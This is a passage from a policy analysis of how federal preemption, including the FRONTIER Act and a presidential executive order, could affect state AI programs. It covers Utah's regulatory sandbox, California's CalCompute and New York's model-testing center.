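Public computing is among the state programs safest from preemption. The executive order told Trump's advisers not to propose preempting state laws on AI computing infrastructure, and the House bills would not stop a state from owning computers. California's plan to fund CalCompute with a surcharge on verification fees is less secure. If developers had to pay the surcharge, it could count as a new obligation connected with outside audits, so federal preemption might leave CalCompute legal but take away this funding.

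The order's funding threat could hurt research more than its lawsuits could. Agencies could ask a state to stop enforcing a law on frontier models in return for federal grants, which public universities such as Binghamton depend on for much of their research. The threat is legally vulnerable because Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal spending, and courts have blocked earlier attempts by presidents to add their own. Conditions must also relate to the purpose of the money. The order tries to establish that connection for broadband funding by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten new networks.

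The FTC's theory could affect a few purchasing conditions. If a supplier changed its model's answers to satisfy a California condition on bias and then sold the changed model to everyone, the FTC might accuse it of misleading other customers. A version made only for the state should carry less legal risk, because the state asked for the change and knows about it.

### A sandbox without AI laws to relax

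If Congress preempted every state law written specifically for AI, Utah would lose its rule that companies disclose their use of AI in certain dealings with consumers and its restrictions on mental-health chatbots. Its sandbox could no longer offer relief from those rules, but few companies have entered it to get that relief.

Doctronic needed relief from the law that lets only licensed professionals renew prescriptions. That law is far older than today's AI and applies to everyone. It would survive as a general law under the FRONTIER Act, so Utah could still enforce it and could therefore still agree not to. The same is true of the dental rules behind Dentacor's trial and the therapy licensing requirement that worried ElizaChat. Insurance, banking and legal practice have similar licensing rules.

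Texas is in a similar position because its sandbox also waives licensing rules and can't waive the core prohibitions of the state's AI law. If Congress preempted that law's duties but left the sandbox provisions in place, the sandbox would offer almost as much as it does now.

Congress would have to override states' professional rules to make a sandbox unnecessary. If a federal law allowed any approved AI to prescribe in every state, Doctronic would no longer need Utah's permission, and Utah would lose the power to demand monthly figures or stop the trial. Existing medical device law could have part of that effect. If the Food and Drug Administration fully approved an AI prescriber as a high-risk device, states could face limits on adding their own safety requirements for it, although they would still license the doctors who used it.

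Preemption could make sandboxes more prominent. If a state could no longer regulate developers, relaxing licensing rules under supervision would be one of the main things left for its AI policy office to do. The office would then build expertise in prescriptions and dental X-rays, because companies would bring it products in those areas.

### Testing models without a state law behind it

The Binghamton center has no legal right to access unreleased models, and the FRONTIER Act would stop New York from granting it one. The second area of section 9 covers any requirement that a developer provide access to a model for outside evaluation. Hochul's promised additions to state law could not include such a requirement unless Congress made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

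The center could still ask developers for access to their models. The bill doesn't forbid developers to grant it voluntarily, and state scientists could keep studying models with published weights. But developers would have less reason to agree, because they could say that a federally licensed verifier had already checked their models.

New York could instead use its software contracts to require that companies give the scientists access to their products. The purchasing clause in the FRONTIER Act protects rules on what the state buys and uses, and a state that wants to test a product before paying for it has a strong legal position under the market-participant doctrine. The contract could also let the scientists publish what they found. This would work for products that the state uses, but not for a model that a company is still testing internally, because the state isn't buying it.

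A state that sued a developer under a general consumer protection law could also demand internal test records as evidence. Such lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, and the court may keep the records secret.

The center might get the best access by becoming a federally licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire one. According to Trahan's summary, the verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. The bill's definition of a verifier doesn't exclude a public university, but a June FAQ from Trahan's office described verifiers as private organizations, so the sponsors may not have had public universities in mind. A developer would also have to choose Binghamton over other verifiers, and the center would have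 to prove that it was independent of the industry.

If federal preemption came without the federal verification system, it would leave New York's scientists with voluntary access, products the state buys, and public models. Those are enough for useful research, but not for reliably checking a frontier developer before a release.

### How both sides use the state experiments

The description of states as laboratories comes from a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Supporters of state AI laws usually quote the part about laboratories, but the condition about risk matters just as much. Brandeis's reasoning supports state sandboxes better than it supports either side on frontier models. A bad prescription in Utah harms a patient in Utah, but a rule on how a company trains its main model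 affects customers everywhere, and so does the lack of one if the model is dangerous.

The House bills are good evidence that Congress learns from states. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" leading state laws, naming those of California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft came soon after Illinois passed its frontier law. However, these state laws imposed duties. Someone who values state experiments can reasonably object to Congress copying the results and then ending the experiments, especially since New York's duties have not yet taken effect and nobody knows how well they work.

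Opponents of state regulation draw on the sandboxes instead. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply to the White House science office for renewable two-year waivers of federal rules. Copying Utah's program, as Representative Kennedy proposes, makes sense if the aim is to find outdated federal rules. But Utah's trials have so far contributed little to its laws, so a federal version should state in advance which rule each trial will test. It should also have staff who can audit the companies, since the White House science office is small and doesn't normally supervise products.

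A federal sandbox would not replace the state ones. Cruz's bill concerns federal rules, so a company like Doctronic could get relief from federal device rules and still need Utah's permission to renew prescriptions there. It could also need a separate agreement in every other state. Companies complain less about this patchwork than about the patchwork of state regulations, perhaps because it relaxes rules. If uniformity were the only aim, it would also be a reason to create a single national license for AI that practices medicine.

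The executive order argues that state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. In his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Kevin Frazier notes that scholars doubt the doctrine against regulating beyond state borders, though he favors a closer look at those limits in AI. A developer would have a better case against a state that discriminated against outside companies or controlled sales that took place entirely elsewhere.

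### Pressure on Republican states

The dispute also divides Republicans in Washington from some in Utah. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans and to protect whistleblowers. The White House told the state Senate's leaders that it opposed the bill, which didn't become law. Governor Cox's September request to Congress included much of what the bill had proposed.

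The administration did not object to Utah's sandbox. The executive order invites the Commerce Department to identify state laws that promote AI innovation, and Utah's 2024 act would be an obvious candidate. A Republican state can therefore win federal approval by relaxing rules but draw objections if it asks developers for information, which pushes states toward the programs from which they learn least about frontier models.

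Broadband money gives the federal government some leverage over these states. Texas received the largest BEAD allocation, about $3.3 billion, and Utah received about $317 million. Only the part not spent on networks is at stake, and Texas already has an AI law that the administration could in theory call onerous. The threat of losing this money might deter states from passing AI laws even if a court would reject it, because a legislature must decide on a bill long before any judge rules on the money. The effect is hard to measure because legislators rarely say which bills they dropped in response.

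### What Congress and the courts would have to decide

Congress would first have to choose between a ceiling, which would block more protective state laws, and a floor, which would allow them. With a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose the federal rule gave every large developer three days to report an incident, and a state gave half of them one day and exempted the rest. The state's rule would be stricter for some companies and weaker for others. A judge could compare the laws as a whole or company by company, and might keep only the stricter part of the state's rule. The bill should say which method to use.

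A preemption clause should also state whether "new" obligations include those already in force, and it should preempt state rules only for the developers that the federal law regulates. Without that limit, neither government would regulate companies below the computing threshold. If Congress wanted states to keep building safety capacity while barring them from setting stricter rules, it could add a savings clause that protects state testing and gives qualified state scientists the right to examine models under federal security rules. Developers would lose some uniformity, but far less than they would under 50 sets of reporting duties.

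Without a federal statute, courts will take up these questions case by case. A judge may have to decide whether the Commerce Department can withhold broadband money from a state over an unrelated AI law, or whether an accurate chatbot becomes deceptive when a state makes its developer correct for bias. Neither ruling would determine whether Utah can waive a licensing rule or New York can buy a computer. The most important case for state programs would be a suit by a developer that lost a sale because it refused a contract requiring it to admit the state's testers. The court would have to decide whether California or New York was choosing a product or regulating a company.
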